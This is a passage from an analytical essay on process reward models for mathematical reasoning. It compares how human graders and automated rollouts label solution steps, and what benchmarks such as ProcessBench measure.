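positive: *C* and *V* and *A* and *I*

neutral: *C* and *V* and *A*, but not *I*

negative: at least one of *C*, *V* and *A* fails.

Only *C* concerns truth, and a step can satisfy it without making a claim. "Let's call the numerator x" asserts nothing that could be wrong, so it satisfies *C* as well as any theorem does. *V* depends partly on the grader, who may take longer than 30 seconds to check a step in an area of mathematics where he or she is rusty. The same step can therefore deserve different labels from different graders, which bears on whether the reward is for correct steps or for steps that graders can approve.

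The other two conditions depend on the surrounding lines. Suppose the problem is to find the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ and the generator starts listing powers (2¹ ends in 2, 2² ends in 4, and so on). The first few lines are Great because they help reveal the pattern. According to the instructions, the grader should switch to Okay somewhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰, because by then the generator is stalling, although "2⁹ = 512, ends in 2" is as correct as "2³ = 8, ends in 8". The instructions allow graders to switch at different points and don't require them to be completely systematic about it.

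### An equation with a missing case

One worked example in the instructions concerns the equation x² + x = 0, whose solutions are 0 and −1.

| Line | Label |
|---|---|
| 1. "The equation is equivalent to x(x + 1) = 0." | Great |
| 2. Provided that x is not 0, dividing both sides by x leaves x + 1 = 0. | Great, or perhaps Okay |
| 3. "Answer: x = −1." | Bad |

Line 2 passes because it is a true conditional statement. The instructions allow the label Okay because a reader may wonder what to do if x is 0. Line 3 fails because the solution is incomplete. But −1 is a solution, so the line is false only if it means that −1 is the *only* solution.

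The fault here is an omission that does not belong to any particular line, since the generator could have dealt with x = 0 before line 2, straight after it, or at the end. A grader who labels steps must still mark one as the failure, and the instructions are to mark the last line, after which nothing can be added.

In a second version of the example, the task is to prove that the equation's solutions are integers. The generator divides by x as before, writes that −1 is an integer and ends with "QED". The grader should mark "QED" as Bad because the proof omits the case x = 0. If the generator first adds that 0 is an integer too, "QED" is good. "QED" means only that the lines above it prove the result, so labeling it requires judging the whole proof.

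Uesato and colleagues' definition probably gives the same labels for the original equation. Line 2 states nothing false, and the solver can add the missing case without undoing that line. If line 2 had divided by x without the condition that x is not 0, it would have lost a solution and should fail under both sets of rules.

### Four cases where the rules come apart

On an ordinary line of a clean solution, the two studies' rules agree. They give different results for less ordinary steps.

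| Kind of step | Label under Lightman and colleagues' rules | Label under Uesato and colleagues' rules |
|---|---|---|
| True but hard to check | Negative | Correct |
| True but idle | Neutral | Correct |
| Valid dead end | Positive, if a sensible person might try it | Correct, unless abandoning it counts as undoing it |
| Follows from an earlier error | None, because labelling has stopped | Incorrect |

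A step can be true but hard to check. Lightman and colleagues' generator succeeded only once in a thousand attempts at simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The successful solution reaches −√3 in more than 20 short lines of trigonometric identities and simple algebra. If the generator had written "this equals −√3" as its first line, that line would have been just as true. A calculator would have shown that the two values match to several decimal places, but the grader would have needed pencil and paper to confirm that they are equal, so the right label would have been Bad. Under Uesato and colleagues' definition, the line would not count as a mistake, because a true equation does not have to be undone and the definition does not require that a step be easy to check.

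In the solution to 48 × 25, the step "48 is even" is true but doesn't help solve the problem. It passes under both sets of rules, but only Lightman and colleagues' graders had a label to mark it as unhelpful.

Another solution from the same study contains a valid dead end. The generator needs a number whose square leaves remainder 2 on division by 23. It tries 3, notes correctly that 9 does not work, and moves on to 5, which does. Trying 3 is reasonable, and the instructions allow Great for such attempts because the researchers wanted to teach models to recover from failed ideas. The appendix's definition, in which a positive step progresses towards the solution, fits less well, because a failed attempt makes progress only by ruling something out. The line about 9 easily passes under Uesato and colleagues' definition, but a longer detour is harder to classify, because the solver has to abandon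 it and the definition leaves unclear whether that counts as undoing it.

So neither label is a truth condition, although truth is part of both. If a grader applies Lightman and colleagues' rules without error, a positive label guarantees that the step states nothing false, but a negative label does not guarantee that the step is false. The one-line jump to −√3, which is true but hard to check, gets the same label as "48 × 25 = 960", which is false. A PRM that learned the rules perfectly would therefore give some true steps the same low score as false ones.

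Condition *I*, which separates insightful steps from merely harmless ones, had little influence on the results. The PRM learned to predict all three labels, but to score a solution the researchers had to count neutral steps as either passes or failures. The PRM selected a correct answer for 78.2% of test problems when neutral steps counted as passes, which removes *I* from the standard, and for 77.4% when they counted as failures, which restores it.

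### Why labelling stops at the first error

The solution about 20! and 200,000 has 16 lines, and the first mistake is in line 3, which factors 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴. That product is 320,000. The next eleven lines correctly count how often each prime divides 20!, without using line 3. Line 15 then uses the wrong factorization and gives 9 as the lower of the two exponents of 2, when it should be 6. Line 16 concludes that the greatest common factor is 320,000, but the correct answer is 40,000.

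The grader marked line 3 negative, rated four alternative versions of that step and stopped, so eleven true lines and two false ones got no label. Lightman and colleagues give two reasons for stopping at the first mistake, neither of which concerns meaning. The first is that it makes process supervision easier to compare with outcome supervision. Both kinds of label show that every step is right in a correct solution and that there is a mistake somewhere in an incorrect one, but step labels also show where the mistake is. Labeling later steps as well would have widened that advantage. The second reason is that it keeps the labeling work similar for the two methods. When there is no final answer to look up, a person judging whether a solution is correct has to look for its first mistake anyway.

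Later papers defend the same practice by arguing that "correct" is hard to apply to steps after an error. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the earliest error. The paper gives the example of a solution that finds x = 2 when x is really 3. The lines after that mistake may follow valid rules of algebra but use the wrong value, so it is hard to decide whether each one is correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also argues that the meaning of a step's correctness may become ambiguous after the first erroneous step.

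It is ambiguous whether graders are being asked if a line is true or if it follows from earlier lines. If every earlier line is true, a line that validly follows from them is also true, so a grader who checks the inference has also checked the conclusion. After a mistake, a line can follow from what the generator has written and still be false, as with line 15.

Stopping at the first error avoids this question. The written instructions are clear enough, since a step that states anything wrong is Bad even if it follows from earlier steps. But if the graders missed nothing, the labels contain no example of a false step that follows validly from earlier ones. The false steps used to train a PRM, such as line 3, also fail to follow. They fit "false" and "does not follow" equally well, and the steps that would have shown the PRM which one the researchers meant are excluded.

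Other researchers do label the steps after a mistake, but their rules differ. In Uesato and colleagues' data, every step from the first major mistake onwards counts as incorrect. Under the guidelines for *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test set of solutions to difficult open-ended problems, annotators must not apply "error carried forward", an examiner's practice of giving credit for sound working from an earlier wrong result. They must mark a step derived from an incorrect step as incorrect, even if its own logic is fine. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which concerns reasoning about sound recordings, a later step may count as correct if it is valid in its immediate context and does not build on the earlier error. If it uses the error as a factual premise, it is incorrect, but annotators record the original mistake as the cause where possible.

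Applied to the solution about 20!, these rules would give the following labels.

| Rule | Line 3 (false) | Lines 4–14 (true, do not use line 3) | Line 15 (false, follows from line 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Lightman and colleagues | Negative | None | None |
| *Hard2Verify* | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect |
| *AudioProcessBench* | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect, because of line 3 |

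The four rules give line 3 the same label but differ on the eleven true lines. Uesato and colleagues describe their label as a verdict on the solution so far, and it makes sense as one, but after the first mistake it contains no information about the step it is attached to. The *Hard2Verify* label does apply to the step itself. It requires the step to follow from correct premises, which is close to what logicians call soundness. None of the four rules would pass line 15 just because it is a valid inference.

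The position of the first error depends on what counts as an error. Annotators for *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical proofs, record every relevant issue up to the first *fatal* error, continuing past minor local defects. In *ProcessBench*, missing conditions or justifications can count as errors if they affect the validity of the solution, so a step that states something true may be the first error because of what the solver left out.

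### What the graders know

Graders' labels also depend on what they can see. Uesato and colleagues gave graders the reference solution. Lightman and colleagues withheld it to avoid biasing graders towards one route to the answer. They did provide the correct final answer, to help graders notice their own misunderstandings. The *ProcessBench* annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics but hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions and told them to still check each step.

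The worry about bias has some support. Uesato and colleagues at first asked annotators to write a corrected version of each mistaken step. The corrections tended to stay close to the reference solution even when the model's earlier steps followed a different, valid approach. The task was also hard to specify precisely, and the researchers dropped it.

How much graders agree depends on whether the final answer is right. The 21 annotators whom Uesato and colleagues accepted, from 91 candidates, had each found the first major mistake in at least three of four test solutions. On training problems labelled by two annotators, which the model usually got wrong, the annotators agreed 92% of the time about the first incorrect step. Cohen's κ, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.915. This score is slightly inflated because the researchers had used the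 same problems to identify and remove unreliable annotators. On solutions with right answers, annotators agreed 87% of the time about whether the reasoning contained any error, but κ was only 0.34, because most of these solutions have no error and two people could agree about 80% of the time by chance.

Uesato and colleagues explain that a wrong answer often comes from a fairly clear mistake, while an error in a solution with a right answer can be subtler. This complicates the idea that step labels supply a standard independent of the outcome, because the labels add most when the final answer is right but a step is wrong, and annotators agreed least in those cases.

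An annotator can apply a label to something that clearly doesn't meet its definition. In one solution to a problem about catching sea creatures, the final answer was right, but an annotator marked the blank line just before it as the first mistake. A blank line contains nothing that could be correct or incorrect, and nobody has to undo it. Uesato and colleagues would have considered the solution correct, but their error count includes the label.

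Other projects have put far more work into each judgment. For *Hard2Verify*, annotators took 90 minutes on average to grade a solution, with web access and mathematical software, and three rounds of review followed. The grader of the solution about 20! spent less than five minutes on it. The problems in *Hard2Verify* are much harder, so the difference is not a fault in the earlier work, but "a person checked this step" can mean very different amounts of checking. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues consulted up to five experts on each solution and kept it only if three agreed on the position of the first error, or that there was none. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, so the benchmark measures agreement with experts only on solutions where the experts reached that level of agreement.

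### Lightman and colleagues' experiment

Lightman and colleagues published the best-known study of process supervision in 2023. They used a version of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, to generate solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition questions. The raw data contain 1,085,590 step labels. After the researchers removed quality-control questions and labels from tasks that graders could not complete, about 800,000 labels remained, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

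The researchers judged graders by how often they agreed with the researchers' own labels. Before the second phase, each grader labelled 30 solutions in which the researchers had marked the steps that one could reasonably call incorrect, and only graders who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time could continue. Further test questions appeared throughout the work. Lightman (2023), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a talk for OpenAI's online forum, said that the team ended up recruiting many doctoral students in mathematics and physics.

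In the second phase, the team mostly selected solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their current PRM scored highly. Apart from occasional errors in the automatic grading of answers, each of these had to contain at least one step that the PRM had scored wrongly, so labels on them were likely to be useful for training the PRM. As a result, the data contain few solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, which is a drawback for studying what a PRM learns from the labels.

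"Let's Verify Step by Step" tested its PRM by having the generator write up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems and taking the one the PRM scored highest. That solution had the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. Lightman's talk gives 72.4% for choosing with an ORM and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The PRM's lead grew as the number of solutions increased.

The comparison with the ORM was not like for like. The ORM trained on ten times as many solutions, drawn at random, while the PRM trained on solutions picked to be difficult for it. Final-answer labels also reward right answers that the generator reached by bad reasoning. New human labels to separate these influences would have cost too much, so the researchers let their large PRM stand in for the graders and trained much smaller reward models on its verdicts. Every small model saw the same solutions, but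 the labels came from one of three sources:

- the large PRM's label for each step, up to the first one it rejected;
- a single label for the whole solution, which was positive only if the large PRM accepted every step;
- a check of the final answer.

Step labels gave the best results with every amount of data, followed by the single label from the large PRM and then the final-answer check. The gap between the two kinds of whole-solution label suggests that it helps to reject right answers with bad working. Step labels help further because they mark where the mistake is, which a reward model trained on whole-solution labels has to infer. However, this experiment counted a step as incorrect if the large PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative. The small models were therefore trained on a model's imitation of human graders, and how much the result shows about correct steps depends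 on how accurate that imitation was.

The large PRM also did better on recent exams, which the researchers used because GPT-4's training data could not have included them. For each problem, they chose among 100 solutions.

| Exam | Problems | ORM, % right | PRM, % right | Most common answer, % right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9 | 86.7 | 80.0 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9 | 80.0 | 71.7 |
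| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8 | 86.7 | 82.2 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1 | 53.2 | 32.8 |
| All | 234 | 63.8 | 72.9 | 61.3 |

American high-school students take AP exams for college credit, and the AMC is a school mathematics competition. The paper's text gives the total as 224, but the subject counts add up to 234. On the three AP exams, the ORM did worse than taking the most common answer. The PRM beat both methods on every exam, including chemistry and physics. Its step labels all came from mathematics problems, so what it learned from them was not limited to one kind of question.

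All these percentages measure how often the final answer is right. They show that a model trained on graders' verdicts is good at finding solutions that end correctly. We would expect this if the verdicts track truth, but also if they track some other feature that usually accompanies a right answer. The paper includes cases where the PRM accepted a wrong step. In one, Alice moves a ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob moves one back, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up as they began. The PRM accepted the generator's claim that, because there are five colours, there are five ways to exchange balls of the same colour. There are actually ten, because Bob has two balls of the relevant colour to choose from.

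Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision directly rewards reasoning that people endorse and encourages models to follow it. Their experiment did not test this, because they did not train a generator on the labels. In his talk, Lightman left open how to use the new labels to train models that write better solutions. He also pointed out that, oddly, GPT-4 could learn to identify wrong steps in solutions but still wrote them.

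## What automated step scores measure

Human step labels are expensive, so Wang and colleagues, in *Math-Shepherd*, score steps without having anyone read them. Each score estimates the step's potential to lead to the right answer, based on several attempts by a model, called the completer, to finish the solution from that step.

The idea comes from Monte Carlo tree search, a method that programs such as AlphaGo use to choose moves in Go. A position in Go is good only insofar as it leads to a win. A line of mathematics can lead to the right answer too, but it can also be true or false, and the true lines may not always be the ones that lead to the right answer.

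### From rollouts to labels

Take the problem 48 × 25 again, with the known answer 1200, and cut the solution off after "48 × 100 = 4800". The completer writes *N* endings from there, and a program compares each final answer with 1200. Wang and colleagues turn the result into a label in one of two ways:

soft label = (number of rollouts that reach the right answer) ÷ *N*

hard label = 1 if at least one rollout reaches it, and 0 otherwise.

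If six of eight rollouts end in 1200, the soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is 1. The same procedure then labels the next step.

To label their training data, Wang and colleagues used a completer with 7 billion parameters and eight rollouts per step. Other models had written the solutions, about 170,000 for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. The PRM learned to predict the hard labels, which they describe as "has potential" and "no potential", more accurate names than "correct" and "incorrect".

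They also used the PRM to train generators, so in this case the step rewards did reach the system that writes the steps. This training raised the accuracy of one generator, Mistral-7B, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Training with an ORM instead gave 81.8% and 31.3%. These figures count only final answers, so they don't show whether the generator's steps were true more often.

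### When the hard label is wrong

Let *p* be the completer's chance of reaching the right answer from a given step in one rollout. If the rollouts are independent, all *N* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, and so

Pr(hard label = 1) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

| Completer's chance of success, *p* | Passes at *N* = 4, % | Passes at *N* = 8, % | Passes at *N* = 64, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8 | 15 | 73 |
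| 0.05 | 19 | 34 | 96 |
| 0.30 | 76 | 94 | almost 100 |

The formula has no term for whether the step is true. If a step is false but the completer recovers from the error 30% of the time, the step passes 94% of the time with eight rollouts. A true step in a hard problem that the completer finishes correctly only 2% of the time fails 85% of the time. A more extreme case is the expression tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which Lightman and colleagues' generator simplified once in a thousand attempts. A true opening line that left those odds unchanged would fail about 99% of the time.

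Sampling more rollouts makes both true and false steps more likely to pass. At *N* = 64, a step from which the completer succeeds 5% of the time passes 96% of the time. As *N* grows, the hard label approaches 1 for every step from which the completer can succeed, and that probably includes most false steps, since a completer can always start the solution again.

Wang and colleagues found something similar when they annotated 160 steps from GSM8K by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and *N* = 4, the hard label agreed with the annotation on 86% of the steps, with a sampling error of about three points. Agreement declined as they added rollouts, and they suggest this was because more false steps passed. The formula predicts a decline on easy problems, where true steps have a high *p* and pass within a few rollouts, so the steps that pass only after further rollouts are mostly false.

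Zhang and colleagues tried requiring more than one success in eight rollouts for a step to count as correct, and their PRMs got worse as they raised the requirement. A strict rule presumably mislabels too many correct steps on hard problems, which the completer seldom solves.

The soft label needs no cut-off. With more rollouts, it gets closer to *p*, and Wang and colleagues found that it also got closer to their own annotations. But in the two cases above, *p* is 0.30 for the false step and 0.02 for the true one, so even a perfect estimate of *p* would rank the false step above the true one.

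Rollouts at every step also take a lot of computation. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces it with OmegaPRM, a version of Monte Carlo tree search that includes a binary search for the first error in a wrong solution. The search runs rollouts from the middle of the solution. If any of them succeeds, it continues in the second half, and otherwise in the first half, until one step is left. A solution with 16 steps needs about four rounds of rollouts instead of 16. The binary search assumes that the labels contain no false positives or negatives. In the solution about 20! and 200,000, the first mistake is in line 3, but nothing uses it until line 15. A completer that starts from line 8 and factors 200,000 afresh would get the right answer, and the search would move on to the second half. It might well mark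 line 15 as the first error, although line 15 follows correctly from line 3.

### The Qwen team's comparison

In January 2025 Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, compared three sources of step labels: rollouts, a larger language model's verdicts on each step, and the human labels in PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released. They trained PRMs on each source, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model, and tested whether each PRM could find mistakes.

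The test was *ProcessBench*, whose solutions come from four problem sets, with GSM8K the easiest and Omni-MATH the hardest. For each solution, the PRM has to pick out the first wrong step or report that there is none. Let *a* be the share of flawed solutions in which it picks the right step, and *b* the share of correct solutions that it clears. The score is their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2*ab* ÷ (*a* + *b*),

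which stays low if either share is low. A PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data, for example, cleared 95.0% of the correct solutions to Omni-MATH problems but located only 4.0% of the errors, and its F1 there is 7.7.

| Source of labels | Solutions in training | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH | F1, average of four sets | Best-of-8, % right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
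| Rollouts (Zhang and colleagues' data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human graders (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The two middle rows are the cleanest comparison because they used the same solutions and differed only in the labels. The human labels were for solutions written by another model, so their lead may not be due to the labels alone. Still, the PRM trained on human labels did best on the two hardest sets, even though it trained on less than a third as many solutions, all to problems from MATH.

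On GSM8K, the rollout labels from Zhang and colleagues' own data gave the best result. But on OlympiadBench, the second-hardest set, the PRM trained on those labels located only 12.7% of the errors and wrongly rejected more than half of the correct solutions. The PRM trained on human labels located 35.7% of the errors and accepted 87.3% of the correct solutions. This fits the calculation above, in which true steps in hard problems often fail. But that calculation can't fully explain the results, because the PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data accepted nearly all correct solutions and missed nearly all errors.

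The last column of the table reverses the order. In best-of-8, a generator writes eight solutions to a problem, the PRM picks one, and only the final answer counts. The PRM trained on Zhang and colleagues' rollout labels came first, the one trained on the model judge's labels second, and the one trained on human labels last. Only one point separates first from last, and all three did worse than taking the most common answer, which was right 66.2% of the time. The PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels was worst on both tests, so the reversal does not hold for rollout labels in general.

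Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that best-of-8 gives credit for right answers even when the working is wrong. When they checked a sample of the generator's right answers by hand, many had errors in the working, and the share was higher on harder problems. Marking down such a solution can lower a PRM's best-of-8 result but never raise it.

*ProcessBench* contains 521 solutions with a right answer and at least one wrong step, which make it possible to test a step's correctness separately from its result. A PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels found the first error in 3 of the 259 such solutions from Omni-MATH (1.2%). The PRM trained on human labels from PRM800K found it in 28.2%, even though PRM800K contains few such solutions.

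Zhang and colleagues got much better results by combining two of the sources. Their consensus filter keeps a solution only if the rollouts and the model judge place the first error at the same step. The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions, and a PRM trained on those did about as well as one trained on all of them with the judge's labels. Their released 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on a larger filtered set, reached an average F1 of 73.5 and found the first error in 56.0% of the Omni-MATH solutions that had right answers but flawed steps.

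### Forecasts and verdicts

Zhang and colleagues argue that rollout labels are weak because they confuse a step's correctness with a forecast of what will happen next. In their view, a step's correctness is deterministic and already settled once the generator has written it. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) similarly claim that correctness is intrinsic to the reasoning and should not vary with the model that continues it.

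Dependence on the completer distinguishes automated step scores from human labels better than determinism does. A completer that always wrote the same ending would give every step a score of exactly 0 or 1, but the score would still be a forecast. Human labels also depend on the grader to some extent, as the 30-second rule shows, but a step that says 48 × 100 = 4801 is wrong no matter who writes the next line.

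A step's score depends on the completer. A completer that ignored the working so far and solved every problem correctly from the beginning would give every step the top score, so its scores would contain no information about the steps. A completer that always built on the lines it was given and made no errors of its own would usually get the wrong answer after a false line, so its scores would come much closer to marking what is false. The first completer would solve more problems, but its scores would be less useful for judging steps. Even the second would give the top score to "48 is odd", because nothing in the rest of the calculation uses that line.

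So it is unclear whether a stronger completer should give better labels, and the evidence is mixed. In 2023 Wang and colleagues found that larger completers produced labels closer to the team's own annotations. They also found that a completer did noticeably worse if its training data left out the test problems, although whether a step is true doesn't depend on what the completer was trained on. In 2026 Xie and colleagues compared hard labels from seven Qwen completers with human labels from PRM800K. Agreement ranged from 61.0% to 66.5% and did not rise with model size. Labels from a mathematical model with 1.5 billion parameters matched the human labels on 65.5% of steps, compared with 63.1% for a general model with 32 billion.

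Researchers also have to combine step scores differently depending on whether they are forecasts or verdicts. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is correct. This does not hold for forecasts. A flawless solution to a hard problem might have forecasts of 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0 after its four steps, which multiply to 0.135 even though success is certain by the end. Zhang and colleagues found that PRMs trained on rollouts chose solutions best when they used only the last step's score, while PRMs trained on human labels or a judge's verdicts did better with the product or minimum of the step scores.

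Zhang and colleagues also found that four publicly released PRMs, including the one from *Math-Shepherd*, gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. Since the lowest score largely decides how a solution ranks, they conclude that these models had drifted from judging the process to judging the outcome. "Drifted" may be unfair to a model trained on forecasts. After the final step, the chance of success is either 0 or 1, so an accurate forecast for a wrong solution should be lowest there. A PRM that scores this way is doing what it was trained to do, even though the name "process reward model" suggests that it judges the process. Zhang and colleagues also applied an ORM with 72 billion parameters to each partial solution in turn. Its average F1 on *ProcessBench* was 38.9, about the same as the 40.1 of their much smaller rollout-trained PRM.

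### Repairing the labels, or doing without rollouts

Recent work either cleans up rollout labels or replaces them. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a PRM trained on plain rollout labels gave the step "481 is prime" a score of 88.9 out of 100, although 481 is 13 × 37. To prevent labels that favour such steps, they have a second language model inspect every successful rollout. A rollout doesn't count in a step's favour if it reached the answer by retracting that step. For one completer, this raised agreement with human labels from 61.0% to 71.0%.

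A PRM trained on the corrected labels scored the claim about 481 at 42.6, and its average F1 on *ProcessBench* was 44.3, compared with 30.4 without the correction. Xie and colleagues then repeatedly let the PRM overwrite labels that differed sharply from its own predictions and retrained it, which raised the F1 to 57.4, about what Zhang and colleagues got from human labels. Part of the gain comes from information that the final answers do not contain, since the second model has to respond to the content of the lines to detect that one retracts another.

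Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, drop most or all of the rollouts. They measure how far a step shifts a language model's probabilities towards the right answer *A* and away from a few wrong answers *B*:

score(*s*) = log [Pr(*A* | *x*, *s*) ÷ Pr(*A* | *x*)] − average over *B* of log [Pr(*B* | *x*, *s*) ÷ Pr(*B* | *x*)].

This method takes 84% less time than computing rollout labels. It still measures progress towards a known answer, but it uses the probability a model assigns to that answer instead of the model's completed attempts. "48 is even" should score close to zero. An unsupported "The answer is 1200" in the first line should score very well, since few lines could raise the probability of 1200 more.

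*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes a method that does not use known answers either. The researchers insert a plus or minus sign after each step and measure the probability that a language model gives each sign. A proposed position *j* for the first error scores well if the model gives a high probability to a plus after every earlier step and to a minus after step *j*. They score many solutions together and train a PRM to find the positions with the best joint score. Its F1 on the four parts of *ProcessBench* averages about 48, compared with about 37 when the same underlying model scores each solution separately. Any standard these labels have comes from the language model's training text, and they do not forecast success, since the method uses no outcomes.

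### The completer as a reader

What a rollout score does for the meaning of a step depends on who completes the solution. The generator *G*⁺, which writes every intermediate quantity one too high and reads it back correctly, earned the same final-answer reward as the ordinary generator *G*. If each generator is its own completer, the same holds at every step. *G*⁺ continues from a relabelled beginning exactly as *G* continues from the original, so

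Pr(right answer | *x*, *F*(*s*₁), …, *F*(*s*ₜ)) with completer *G*⁺ = Pr(right answer | *x*, *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ) with completer *G*.

The soft labels therefore have the same expected value, and the hard labels have the same chance of being 1, so "48 × 100 = 4801" scores as well as "48 × 100 = 4800". Rewarding each step instead of each solution makes the signal more frequent but no more sensitive to the notation. This arrangement is realistic, since in Luo and colleagues' method the solutions that need labels are themselves rollouts from the completer.

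A separate completer changes the result. If it has learned ordinary mathematics, it will treat 4801 as 4801, divide by 4 and get 1200.25. Using a private code then lowers the generator's score, because the completer has to work from the generator's lines and doesn't share the code. In *Math-Shepherd*, the completer was a different model from those that wrote the solutions, and all of them had been trained on ordinary mathematical text.

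How much the code lowers a step's score depends on how the completer treats errors. If the completer always builds on what it is given, the line about 4801 gets a hard label of 0. If it recalculates 48 × 100 in 30% of its rollouts, the line has a 94% chance of getting a hard label of 1 at *N* = 8, as an honest mistake would. Some departures from ordinary meaning would not lower the score even if the completer never recalculated. For example, after "there are 2 days in a day", from the solution about Tyrion's face masks, a completer only has to multiply 6 by 2 to get the right answer.

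A separate completer brings in a public standard, but that standard comes from the completer's training text. The reward reflects the part of the standard that affects the final answer. It also reflects the completer's limits, since a true step still scores badly if the completer cannot use it.

### Whether outcomes could be enough in theory

Someone might answer that outcomes contain all the information about steps that training needs, if there are enough of them. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a result of this kind. They assume that every step has a true reward, but the data record only the total for each solution. A learner picks, from a given set of candidates, the step-reward function whose totals fit the data best. For any generator π, with high probability,

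|*J*′(π) − *J*(π)| ≲ *H*^(3/2) · √(*C* · log(|*R*| ÷ δ) ÷ *n*).

*J*(π) is the expected total reward of the generator π under the true reward function, and *J*′(π) is its expected total reward under the learned one. *H* is the number of steps, *n* the number of solutions in the data, |*R*| the number of candidate reward functions, and δ the probability that the bound fails. *C* measures how much more often π takes a given step in a given situation than the generator that supplied the data. The sign ≲ means that the inequality holds up to a constant factor. The error approaches zero as *n* grows, and Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from outcomes is not fundamentally harder than learning from steps, apart from factors that grow as a power of *H*.

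Two of the conditions fit mathematical solutions badly. One is that the total must be the sum of the true step rewards. A check on the final answer is not such a sum, because two errors that cancel earn full marks. The other is that *C* must be moderate. When a language model writes text, each situation is the whole text so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing a related training method, that *C* then loses its advantage over a measure for whole solutions, which can grow exponentially with length.

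Even where the theorem applies, it concerns the total reward of a solution. Jia and colleagues point out that errors on individual steps can be large and still cancel out. In text, where each step extends what is already there, we can construct such errors at will. Let φₜ be any number that depends on the solution up to step *t*, with φ equal to 0 at the start and at the end, and replace each step reward *r*ₜ with *r*ₜ + φₜ − φₜ₋₁. Every step may now have a different reward, but each total is the same as before, so no amount of outcome data can distinguish the two reward functions. The theorem assumes that steps have a true reward and concerns learnability, that is, how many solutions it takes to find a generator that scores well on that reward. A generator can achieve a high total even if the reward of each step, let alone its meaning, is undetermined.

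A second theorem in the same paper concerns the change in the forecast, *q*ₜ − *q*ₜ₋₁, which *Rewarding Progress* recommends as a step reward. Jia and colleagues prove that such a reward leads to the same best generator as the final-answer reward, whichever completer makes the forecasts. For written solutions the reason is simple. The changes add up to

(*q*₁ − *q*₀) + (*q*₂ − *q*₁) + … + (*q*_T − *q*_{T−1}) = *q*_T − *q*₀,

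where *q*_T is 1 or 0, depending on the final answer, and *q*₀ is the completer's chance before the solution begins, which is the same for every solution to the problem.

This complicates the idea that a separate completer would expose *G*⁺. Suppose a completer trained on ordinary mathematics has an 80% chance of solving 48 × 25 unaided, and its forecasts are as follows.

| After the line | Forecast for *G* | Change | Forecast for *G*⁺ | Change |
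|---|---|---|---|---|
| "25 is a quarter of 100" | 0.90 | +0.10 | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| "48 × 100 = 4800" or "= 4801" | 0.95 | +0.05 | 0.30 | −0.60 |
| "4800 ÷ 4 = 1200" or "4801 ÷ 4 = 1200" | 1.00 | +0.05 | 1.00 | +0.70 |
| Total | 2.85 | +0.20 | 2.20 | +0.20 |

The completer does penalise the line about 4801 by 0.60, but the next line recovers the full amount by stating the right answer, so both generators end with a total of 0.20. Training would still discourage the private code if it credited each step only with its own reward, but not if it maximised the total.

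Rewarding the forecast itself would favour *G*, by 2.85 to 2.20. But Jia and colleagues prove that this reward can lead to a worse generator. This might happen through padding, since each repetition of "48 is even" would add about 0.8 to the reward.

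## The argument that rewarding steps fixes what they mean

Human step labels seem to supply what outcomes lack, a standard that each line has to meet on its own. A defender of step rewards can turn this into an argument:

1. What a state was selected or trained to do helps to fix its content.
2. Step labels reward each step for meeting a condition of its own.
3. That condition is the step's correctness.
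4. So the step has that correctness condition as its content.

This argument is a reconstruction and does not appear in full in any of the works it draws on. Philosophers developed the first premise to explain the minds of animals and people. The second and third premises depend on what process supervision researchers think their labels reward.

The conclusion does not strictly follow, because training only *helps* to fix a step's content. Other facts about the step, such as the public language the generator writes it in and the inferences that lead to and from it, might also help and might outweigh its training.

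### Content from function

Premise 1 is the central claim of teleosemantics, which starts from biological functions. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive and pass on hearts like theirs. Pumping is therefore its function, and a heart that cannot pump is defective even if it thumps. Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), and David Papineau, in *Reality and Representation* (1987), applied this idea to mental states. Its main attraction is that it explains how a mental state can misrepresent. A state whose function is to indicate fire can misrepresent by occurring when there is no fire, whereas smoke cannot, because it has no such function.

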